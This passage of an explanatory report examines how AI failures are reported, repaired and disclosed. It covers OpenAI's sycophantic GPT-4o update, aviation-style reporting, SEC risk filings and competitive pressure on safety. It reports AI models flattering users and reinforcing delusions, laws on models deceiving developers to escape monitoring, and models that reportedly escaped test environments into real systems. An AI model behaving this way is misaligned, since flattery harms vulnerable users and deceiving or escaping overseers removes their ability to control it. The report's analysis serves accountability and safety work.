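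The software sometimes mislabels the response to a failure. For an incident in which ChatGPT falsely claimed that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons, the software recorded a restriction, but the restriction mentioned in the article concerned Apple's news summaries. In another entry, it labelled an executive's remark to a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you", as a denial. An AI judge compared 375 extracted statements with the original articles and found 86.7% of them faithful. The sorting was about as consistent as that of two human annotators, although both they and the software had only the names of the 32 types, not definitions. These errors should not greatly affect the broad pattern. The larger problem is that when an article does not report the outcome of a repair, more careful sorting cannot recover it.

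To find out which responses work, researchers would have to follow the same systems over time and record whether the failure came back. Popchanovska and colleagues propose this as the next step.

### What aviation collects and AI reporting leaves out

Repairs matter more if they reach other organisations with the same fault. Aviation is the usual model for this. Its reporting systems cover accidents and near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was hurt. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they can reveal a danger before it kills anyone. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. It removes names before publishing a report, and the US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

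Aviation investigators also look for causes beyond the last mistake. Ezell and colleagues describe a method that sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, the supervision, and the organisation. For the Uber crash in Arizona, the causes would range from the driver's phone use to the company's decision to put only one person in each car. Investigators who stopped at the first level would recommend a more careful driver and leave the other causes in place for the next driver.

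AI reporting laws are narrower. Sidhu and colleagues compare several:

- The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". These are deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline is two days for infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for the rest.
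- California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. It covers deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from catastrophic risks, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version would have applied only to disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

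Apart from the clause about deception, these rules mostly apply only after harm has happened. If a doctor notices that an AI scribe has added a drug nobody mentioned and deletes it, the law doesn't require anyone to report the error, although the next doctor may miss the same one. Waymo's cars passed school buses without hitting anyone, so NHTSA's requirement to report automated-vehicle crashes did not cover the violations. The public learned of them because the buses had cameras. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses.

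Aviation's reporting system would not be easy to copy. Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit another aircraft, but chatbot users may never learn that an answer was wrong. There would also be far more reports to read, many of them about trivial errors. People can sometimes be identified from their logs even after their names are removed. Companies would probably still fear lawsuits unless the law gave them something like the waiver for pilots.

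A broader duty to report could still be useful if the reports collected the right information. The European Commission's draft form has fields for the dates when an incident began, was detected and ended. The first two dates would show how long failures go unnoticed, which only small studies like Paul and Nandy's can estimate at present. But the form does not define the end, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. It could be the day the harm stopped or the day the provider repaired the system. A provider that switched a product off on Monday, repaired it on Friday and saw the failure return a month later could give any of several end dates. A follow-up report after, say, six months would at least record whether the failure had come back.

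It is hard to tell whether AI companies learn from one another's failures, because they publish so few details. According to Mills, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta confirmed in 2026 that models had escaped from test environments, in some cases into real companies' systems. Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, CNN reported on Meta in August and The Indian Express reported on Google in September, but this order does not show whether the later companies ran their tests before or after the first warning. A shared register of when each failure happened and when the company announced it would answer that question.

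When a dangerous fault turns up in one aircraft, the aviation regulator can also order every operator of that type to inspect or repair their aircraft, and it has a register of the aircraft concerned. Nobody has a similar register of the products that contain downloaded copies of Whisper.

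## Decisions inside companies and between them

A company can learn of a failure before releasing a product and still release it. The people who spotted the problem may have no power to stop the release, or the managers who decide may have targets that the release would help them meet. If one company's product runs on another's model, each may expect the other to deal with the problem. OpenAI's release of an overly flattering chatbot in April 2025 is unusually well documented, because the company published two accounts of it and reporters later interviewed its staff.

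### The flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model to give answers that score highly on a combination of signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

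Before the release, the automated tests of ability and behaviour looked good on the whole. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. The users who got the new version liked it. They were also more likely to come back every day, four employees told the New York Times for its investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

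None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. Yet its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own written rules for its models prohibited it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behaviour clearly went against those rules.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's account implies that managers had to weigh vague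 unease against good metrics. If the employees are right, managers overrode a correct diagnosis of a failure mode that a researcher had described in 2021.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that the chatbot was calling them geniuses. When one of them jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

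So OpenAI could withdraw the worst of the flattery without any new technique, but the version it restored, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

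### What OpenAI changed, and what later models show

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates. Most importantly, it promised that problems such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. That promise addresses what went wrong in April, but outsiders cannot tell whether a tester's objection has since stopped a launch.

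They can look at the models instead. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the standard model in August 2025, a little over three months after the withdrawal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. A model trained to lower a score may improve more on that score than in other respects, so outside tests are more convincing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit of the chatbots as users see them, found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, but still found substantial levels of bad behaviour in the newer model.

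OpenAI made a further update in October 2025 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65–80%. The company could evidently fix much of the problem once it trained and tested for it.

Some sycophancy remains across the industry. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies. In each message, a person asked for advice about a choice, such as how much money to share with someone else, while leaning one way. On average, every model gave more arguments for the person's inclination than against it, and the imbalance showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. A Stanford study, described by Gubailovsky in the Russian magazine TechInsider (November 2026), found that the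 problem had grown. The researchers tested 20 newer models for 50 widely cited quirks of language models. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, after an average of about 16 months, but agreeing with the user was one of three that had become stronger.

These results need not contradict OpenAI's, because "sycophancy" covers several behaviors. A company can train a model to stop calling people geniuses while the model still picks the arguments they would like to hear. Since models from all 17 companies show the same tendency, OpenAI's release process cannot be the main reason chatbots are sycophantic. It better explains how an unusually flattering version reached the public.

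### Safety staff who can only advise

The testers at OpenAI could comment on the update but could not stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that every organisation using advanced AI should say publicly who can stop a system, rather than just recommend stopping it, and who answers for going ahead despite a serious warning. Its model is a rocket launch, where each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. *The Law of Stop* (2026) likewise separates the authority to interrupt a system from the technical means of doing so. OpenAI had the means, since it restored the old version in only a day.

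Many construction and manufacturing firms have *stop work* programmes, which let any worker who sees a danger halt the job. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes something similar for training advanced AI. Junior technical staff could pause a training run immediately, but only senior staff could extend the pause. A company could apply the same rule to releases. In April 2025, delaying a release by a week would have given OpenAI time to test for sycophancy.

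Vetoes also have a cost. Suppose ten people can each delay a release, and each of them wrongly objects to 5% of good releases, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects to a good release is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40,$$

so the company would delay four good releases in ten. That may be acceptable if a delay lasts two days, but hardly if it lasts three months. It is a reason to keep the first pause short, as the proposal for training runs does.

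Staff have complained for years that they have too little authority. In interviews that Rismani and colleagues held in 2022, people who had found a problem often could not delay a launch. Newer research suggests that this is only one of several obstacles. For example, more authority would not help an employee who doesn't know how to test for a failure. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng and Balayn, 2026) reviewed 161 studies from six years in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed practitioners. Barriers that persisted included too little training, uneven support from the organisation, and a shortage of methods suited to everyday work.

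*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four AI organisations. All of them had public principles, ethics initiatives and formal governance, but these had limited influence on strategic decisions made under competitive pressure. The paper concludes that the cause is structural, because more developed governance did not remove the problem. But since all four organisations had the same weakness, comparing them cannot show how much difference it would make to give ethics staff a veto. That would require at least one similar company, and preferably several, whose ethics staff had one.

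People who have a say in a decision, or even a veto, may still not use it. At a 2024 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson listed reasons employees do not raise safety concerns, including rigid hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who worked closely with users but had little authority in their team and had to compromise on methods they considered important.

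Interviews help reveal how such decisions feel to the people involved, but people's explanations depend on their role. A safety researcher is more likely to blame a lack of authority, while a manager is more likely to blame an unclear warning. The two accounts of OpenAI's vibe check differ in this way. Accounts written after a failure also leave out the launches where managers overruled a tester and nothing went wrong, so they cannot show how often testers' doubts are justified.

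According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI now requires alignment tests that can block a model even before its own staff use it widely, and it paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards. OpenAI introduced these rules in response to the model's hacking abilities and an earlier security incident. They show that a company can make safety checks binding when it considers the danger serious enough, but they are not evidence that a complaint about a chatbot's personality would now carry the same weight.

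### Targets that count use

The managers who overruled the testers had figures to support their decision. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI hired a firm to measure how often people used the product. Some colleagues objected, because until then the company had cared mainly about impressive research. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokesperson defended this measure, saying that people return to useful products.

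That is often true, but return visits also rise if a product is habit-forming, and the figure doesn't distinguish the two. Rare harm is even harder to see in such data. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people among 800 million. The estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. Suppose an A/B test of an update covers 10,000 people, seven of whom would show such signs anyway. If the update raises that number by half, the test will contain ten or eleven. Someone counting the cases couldn't be confident that the update was responsible, because chance alone would produce ten or more about one time in six. Among 800 million users, the same increase would affect another 280,000 people.

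At the time of the April release, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These are the cases reporters could find, so they don't show how common such crises are or how many would have happened without the chatbot.

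User ratings can favour a harmful version even if the company ignores return visits. In two experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng (2025) found that talking to a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone and more convinced that they were right. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that people like flattery only up to a point. They had 1,500 people make decisions with help from either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. People rated the more sycophantic one slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on a five-point scale. The ordinary chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic, so users may like some validation but dislike more. This would help to explain why every company's models flatter people a little, and why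 OpenAI's users objected when the flattery increased. It doesn't explain why people in OpenAI's own A/B test liked the new version. They may have reacted to other improvements in the update, or the flattery may have taken longer than the test to become annoying.

The same experiment gives reason to doubt that every sycophantic answer does harm. Advice from the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, because it also gave them facts and counterarguments. This effect almost disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot. But these were mostly healthy decisions about money, policy and forecasts, made in a few minutes, so they provide little evidence about how a chatbot affects someone who talks to it for hours a day during a crisis.

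OpenAI's priorities conflicted again in October 2025. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The goals in the accompanying memo included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The company had much better tests for sycophancy by then, so another release like April's was not inevitable, but the target gave employees a reason to prefer a warmer model whenever the tests were inconclusive.

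Adding a target for reducing harm might not solve this. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. Similarly, a product team with a target for reducing complaints could meet it by making the complaint button harder to find.

### Getting used to warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalization of deviance* for the way people come to accept a warning sign after it has appeared several times without disaster. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas burned past the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage to these seals, but engineers had found damage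 after several earlier flights. They analysed it and concluded that enough of a safety margin remained, and the shuttle kept flying. Each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, so the damage came to seem normal. In Vaughan's account, this did not require anyone to break the rules or knowingly risk lives.

A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Challenger disaster happened on the shuttle's 25th mission. If every mission had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would still have been $(24/25)^{24}$, or about 38%.

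The accident also shows how a veto can fail. NASA asked for everyone's agreement before a launch. The evening before this one, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in such cold weather, but NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it before the final checks.

OpenAI's updates fit this pattern in some respects. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before April. If they judged each version mainly against the previous one, a flattering March version would have made the April version seem less unusual. When the April version failed, OpenAI treated restoring the March version as the fix.

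Other facts fit Vaughan's theory less well. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else could and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, which people don't do with a sign they have come to regard as normal. Because the company did not search conversations for distress, its staff could hardly have got used to seeing it. Missing information and a preference for usage figures explain most of what happened without the theory.

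To demonstrate normalisation, a researcher would need to follow the same warning sign through a series of decisions and see the accepted limit move. Vaughan could do this because the official investigation left a large archive of NASA's internal documents. AI companies rarely make such records public, so *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues by analogy with earlier disasters in other fields. It recommends sensible precautions: senior posts for safety staff, critical reviews after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong.

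### One company's model in another's product

Even if a provider makes good decisions about its own chatbot, people may use its model through another company's product. An early example was Replika, an app for creating an AI friend, which around 2020 used an OpenAI language model that outside developers could access over the internet. Many users fell in love with their companions, and sexual conversations were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, upset users wrote on forums that they relied on their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings.

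Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model behind Replika's app and found that it sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with disturbing, detailed guidance. But users talked to the model through the app, so Replika could more easily notice which of them were in trouble. Replika could also redesign the app, but only OpenAI could retrain the model.

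Some OpenAI staff thought it was too risky to let Replika use the model, while others thought adults should be free to decide for themselves. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI changed its usage policy to forbid developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger told the Times that some of the harm from chatbots designed to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

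A usage policy sets out what a deployer may build and lets the provider cut off customers who break it. This protects the provider's reputation better than it protects users, because an app that loses access to one model can switch to another. A contract can also make the deployer responsible for testing, but a small company may still lack the skill to test well or knowledge of how the provider trained the model.

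Someone building a companion app today would face much the same division. The developer can test the app before release, but the result may soon be out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested one model twice through the same programming interface, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. A service may also withdraw the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested 15 models through an online service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August the service had withdrawn ten of them, the first batch only five days after the tests ended. A deployer whose model is withdrawn has to choose a new one and either repeat the safety tests within weeks or skip them.

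The developer can influence the model through standing instructions sent with every user message. OpenAI trains its models to put its own instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. If this works, a developer can tell the model never to give dieting advice, and users cannot override the rule. The main GPT-5 model did worse than its predecessor on tests of this ranking, but GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 99.99%. Obeying explicit instructions is only part of the problem, though. As OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 system card, standing instructions generally affect a model's answers less than further training does, and a deployer that rents a model often cannot retrain it.

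Providers are beginning to see more of what happens in their customers' products. OpenAI now checks every outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, such as a web browser, for signs that the model is acting against people's intentions. That check would not cover an app that only chats, and it would miss many failures that depend on local knowledge. New York City's chatbot for explaining the law to businesses, for example, gave them wrong information that put employees' and tenants' rights at risk. Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society pointed out at the National Academies workshop that the people harmed would have to know which law applied and file a complaint themselves. They had never used the chatbot, so they had no reason to report an error to the city or to whoever supplied the model.

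Nobody knows how many deployers add their own safeguards. BSI's survey counted AI governance programmes, but such a programme might consist of filters and regular tests or of a single policy document. Many organisations buy AI tools because they cannot build them, as Hatim Rahman of Northwestern University told the workshop, and these organisations are also the least able to test what they buy. If dividing responsibility between providers and deployers is an important cause of harm, the same model should harm people more often in other firms' products than in its provider's own. Checking this would require records of use and harm from both the provider and the other firms, but each company currently holds only its own.

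## Who pays for a failure: costs, competition and disclosure

A provider and a deployer may both know about a failure and be able to prevent it, yet do nothing because other people bear most of the cost. Economists call a cost an *externality* when it falls on people other than those whose decisions cause it. For example, when a wrong face-recognition match puts someone in jail for months, the software's maker loses nothing unless somebody sues it or stops buying from it.

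### When a fix pays for society but not for the company

Let $s$ be the effort a company puts into safety, for instance by testing more or adding a safeguard. This effort costs $c(s)$ and lowers the expected harm $H(s)$. If the company bears a share $\lambda$ of the harm, through compensation, fines and lost business, it will choose the effort that minimises

$$c(s) + \lambda H(s).$$

Society bears all of the harm, so the level of effort $s$ that is best for society minimises $c(s) + H(s)$. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the further the company's effort falls below that level.

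Suppose, with invented figures, that a fix costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of harm, for a net gain to society of $8 million. A company that bears 10% of the harm saves only $1 million, so it would lose $1 million by making the fix. It gains only if it bears more than 20% of the harm.

A company with a small $\lambda$ will still spend something on reducing harm. Suppose the expected harm is $64 million and each million dollars spent on prevention halves the remaining harm. For society, even the fifth million is worth spending, because it cuts the harm from $4 million to $2 million. A company that bears 10% of the harm saves $3.2 million with its first million and $1.6 million with its second, but only $0.8 million with its third, so it stops at two. It can truthfully report that it has cut the harm by three-quarters, even though another $3 million would have prevented $14 million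 of the remaining $16 million.

Dividing responsibility makes a fix less likely. If a provider and a deployer each bear 15% of the $10 million cost, the $2 million fix would save them $3 million together but only $1.5 million each. Neither will pay for the fix alone, though both would gain if they split its cost.

Nobody publishes $\lambda$, and companies may not know it themselves, so researchers have looked for signs of it in the documents where companies must disclose their financial risks to investors.

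### What companies tell their investors

Companies with shares listed in the United States file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The "Risk Factors" section must describe the most significant risks to the company or its shares. False or incomplete filings can lead to penalties, lawsuits or criminal charges, as *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) explains. A risk is *material*, and must be disclosed, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Harm to other people counts only if it could become a cost to the company.

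Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether companies had disclosed the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. A language model assigned each incident, and each passage about AI in the filings' risk sections, to one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, its labels closely matched a human coder's.

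The researchers next checked whether the company's filings in force when the incident began mentioned the incident's type of risk, and whether its next filing did. For example, the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, already covered the type of risk involved when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. But no filing before or after mentioned the type of risk involved when changes to Google's search engine that same month cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

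Only 1,901 incidents could be matched this way, mostly because the others involved no company that files with the SEC. In 50% of the matched incidents, the company did not disclose that type of incident either before or after it happened. Filings covered the type of incident for 67% of *system failures* (errors, breakdowns or attacks on a system), but for only 2% of *social system harms* (damage to the supply of information, to democracy or to the distribution of power).

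The cost model predicts this if companies bear more of the cost of system failures. Someone injured by a car can sue its maker, but few people can sue over a general decline in the quality of news. The wording of the filings is consistent with this. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety and limitations of AI systems, the relevant passages named only the company itself as the possible victim.

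Differences between companies do not explain why prior disclosure was so much more common for system failures (62%) than for social system harms (1%). Alphabet had disclosed the risk beforehand for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. The researchers also shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year to estimate how often disclosures would match incidents by chance. This produced prior disclosure for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. Much of the coverage of system failures therefore reflects which companies had them and when, but disclosure for social system harms was far below the level expected by chance.

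### Why more disclosure may not mean more cost

The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The improvement was very uneven:

| Type of incident | Never disclosed, earlier | Never disclosed, recently |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demean groups | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since) |
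| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since) |

The number of incidents of undisclosed types stayed at about 25 to 35 a quarter. Their share of all incidents fell because incidents of disclosed types rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. Companies began to disclose many types of risk at about the same time, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which suggests a common cause rather than a response to each company's own failures.

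The increase in AI risk disclosures need not mean that failures have become more costly for companies. General warnings are easy to write, and they may protect a company if investors later complain that they weren't told of a risk. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of cybersecurity which found that, after SEC guidance in 2011, companies disclosed the risk of attacks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the disclosures became less useful for predicting which companies would be attacked. Regulators have recently taken more interest in what companies say about AI, but lawsuits over these statements are still rare, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation*.

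Company size also affects disclosure, because the SEC's test compares a possible loss with the whole company. A company deciding whether to fix a fault instead compares the loss with the price of the fix. If a company with $100 billion in revenue expects to lose $10 million from a fault, it has a good reason to spend $2 million on a repair, but investors would hardly care about either sum. This may be why Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. A missing disclosure can therefore mean that the harm cost the company nothing, that it cost too little to matter to investors, or that the company omitted something it should have disclosed. The study had no data on costs, so its results could not show which of these was true.

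The study's coverage is also limited, because OpenAI, which had more incidents than any other company in the study except Alphabet, was not among those that filed with the SEC. The matching is generous, since a single vague sentence about AI errors can count as disclosure of a specific failure. If the researchers had required a closer description of the incident, they would have found less disclosure.

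### Incidents in later filings

A stricter test is whether a company mentions the incident itself. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 incidents since 2019 to 21 listed American companies and searched each company's filings for the 12 months after each incident. The filings clearly identified four incidents and reported only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, for three more. For another 278, they discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms, but only 84 of these matched the incident on both. The researchers also read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently unreported incidents and found no disclosure that their search had missed.

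The few reported incidents mostly affected the company's accounts or led to formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million after its pricing software led it to overpay for houses, and General Motors reported an impact of $478 million at its driverless-taxi company, Cruise. Zillow is an unusually clear case of a company bearing most of the cost of its own error.

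If companies mainly tell investors about costs to the company, the severity of the harm to others should make little difference to whether they disclose an incident. Filings reported two of the 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and four of the 215 mildest (1.9%). With so few reported cases, this comparison is almost useless, because the study could reliably have detected a difference only if filings had reported at least about 13% of the severe incidents.

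AI developers in the United States have no broad duty to tell the public about dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose adding a separate entry for AI incidents to the form that companies use for urgent news, modelled on the SEC's 2023 rule for cyberattacks. This would produce more specific reports, but only of incidents that matter to investors, so most harm to the public would still go unreported.

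Disclosure can change $\lambda$ as well as reflect it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But software harms can be harder to count than mine injuries, because a company may not know how many people its software has wrongly turned down.

### Share prices after incidents

If investors expect a failure to be expensive for a company, its share price should fall when they hear about it. Researchers estimate this effect with an *event study*. They use the movement of a market index to predict how much the share price would have changed that day without the news, and subtract that from the actual change. If a share that normally moves with the index falls by 5% on a day when the index falls by 2%, the estimated loss from the news is 3%.

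*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average loss of 21.04% after AI incidents. The study covers only five American companies, so one disastrous case could account for much of the average, though a loss that large would give any board a strong reason to prevent the next incident. The companies also had a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without AI incidents, so investors may have been reacting partly to other troubles.

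Event studies are poorly suited to the giant companies that dominate the incident databases. A $1 billion cost is 0.1% of the value of a $1 trillion company, whose shares can easily move 1% in a day for unrelated reasons. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) adds that news about one AI company can also move the index. In the earlier example, if the incident caused the index's 2% fall, the true loss was 5%, and the study would underestimate it.

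Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk when they read the filing, in which case part of the fall in the share price came before the incident. Or the companies that disclose more may be large ones that can absorb a loss. Disclosure gives companies a reason to reduce the risk in the first case, but it may have no effect in the second.

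### How competition could reduce safety effort

Competition can stop a company from fixing a failure even if the company bears all the harm. Suppose a $2 million fix would save the company $10 million in harm but delay a release by a month, losing it $9 million of profit to a rival. The fix would then cost the company $11 million, which is more than it saves. It would still be worthwhile for society, because most of the lost profit would go to the rival.

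The rival has the same problem. In this invented example, two companies can each release a product now or wait and test it, and the table shows one company's profit in millions of dollars:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 10 | 6 |
| Company releases now | 13 | 8 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by releasing now. The same is true for the rival, so both release now and each earns 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. So a company might sincerely ask for a law that makes everyone wait, while still releasing early until that law exists.

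The result changes if customers can tell which product is untested and avoid it. Releasing early against a rival that waits might then earn only 9 instead of 13, so each company would prefer to wait as long as it expected the other to wait. Competition can therefore improve safety where buyers can compare it, as they can with crash-test ratings, and reduce it where they can compare only price, speed and ability.

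There are few well-documented cases of a company dropping a particular safeguard because of a rival's progress. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo does not establish that the company removed a safeguard to meet its target for daily users. The four organisations in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* were all under competitive pressure, so comparing them cannot show whether their ethics staff would have had more influence without it. The best evidence would be an internal record of a manager rejecting a test or a delay because of a competitor's schedule, but companies have little reason to publish one.

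Investors may add to the pressure. AI-linked shares in Asia fell sharply in September 2026 after the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, according to Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026). Investors may have expected slower development to reduce profits, but the executives had also warned of threats to humanity, and that warning alone could have alarmed investors.

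### Anthropic's voluntary delay

Some companies do hold back even when no law requires it. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but announces several voluntary steps by Anthropic, the company he heads. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and security against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

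Amodei hopes that such steps will start a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. When a few do, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In the cost model, this makes safety effort cheaper, because a company recovers part of its spending by attracting better staff. The effect is limited to practices that recruits can see and care about, and the evidence for it is Amodei's own experience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates may name a practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about its importance.

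People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four, according to the same forecasting model. Both men could be right, because a delay can use up much of a company's lead and still do little to slow dangerous technology.

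Outsiders cannot easily check the cost of the pause to Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei's essay announcing the pause appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. A company at that point could want to impress new investors with its caution, but it could just as well fear that they would dislike a delay.

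The pause in releases is probably better evidence of restraint than the training delay, because customers pay nothing for a finished model that the company hasn't released. The pause also concerned a known failure, filters that miss misuse. Neither step targeted everyday failures such as an invented sentence in a medical record. A company may be very careful about catastrophes, which could destroy the company too, and still have little reason to prevent small harms to strangers.

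### Reputation, customers, courts and insurers

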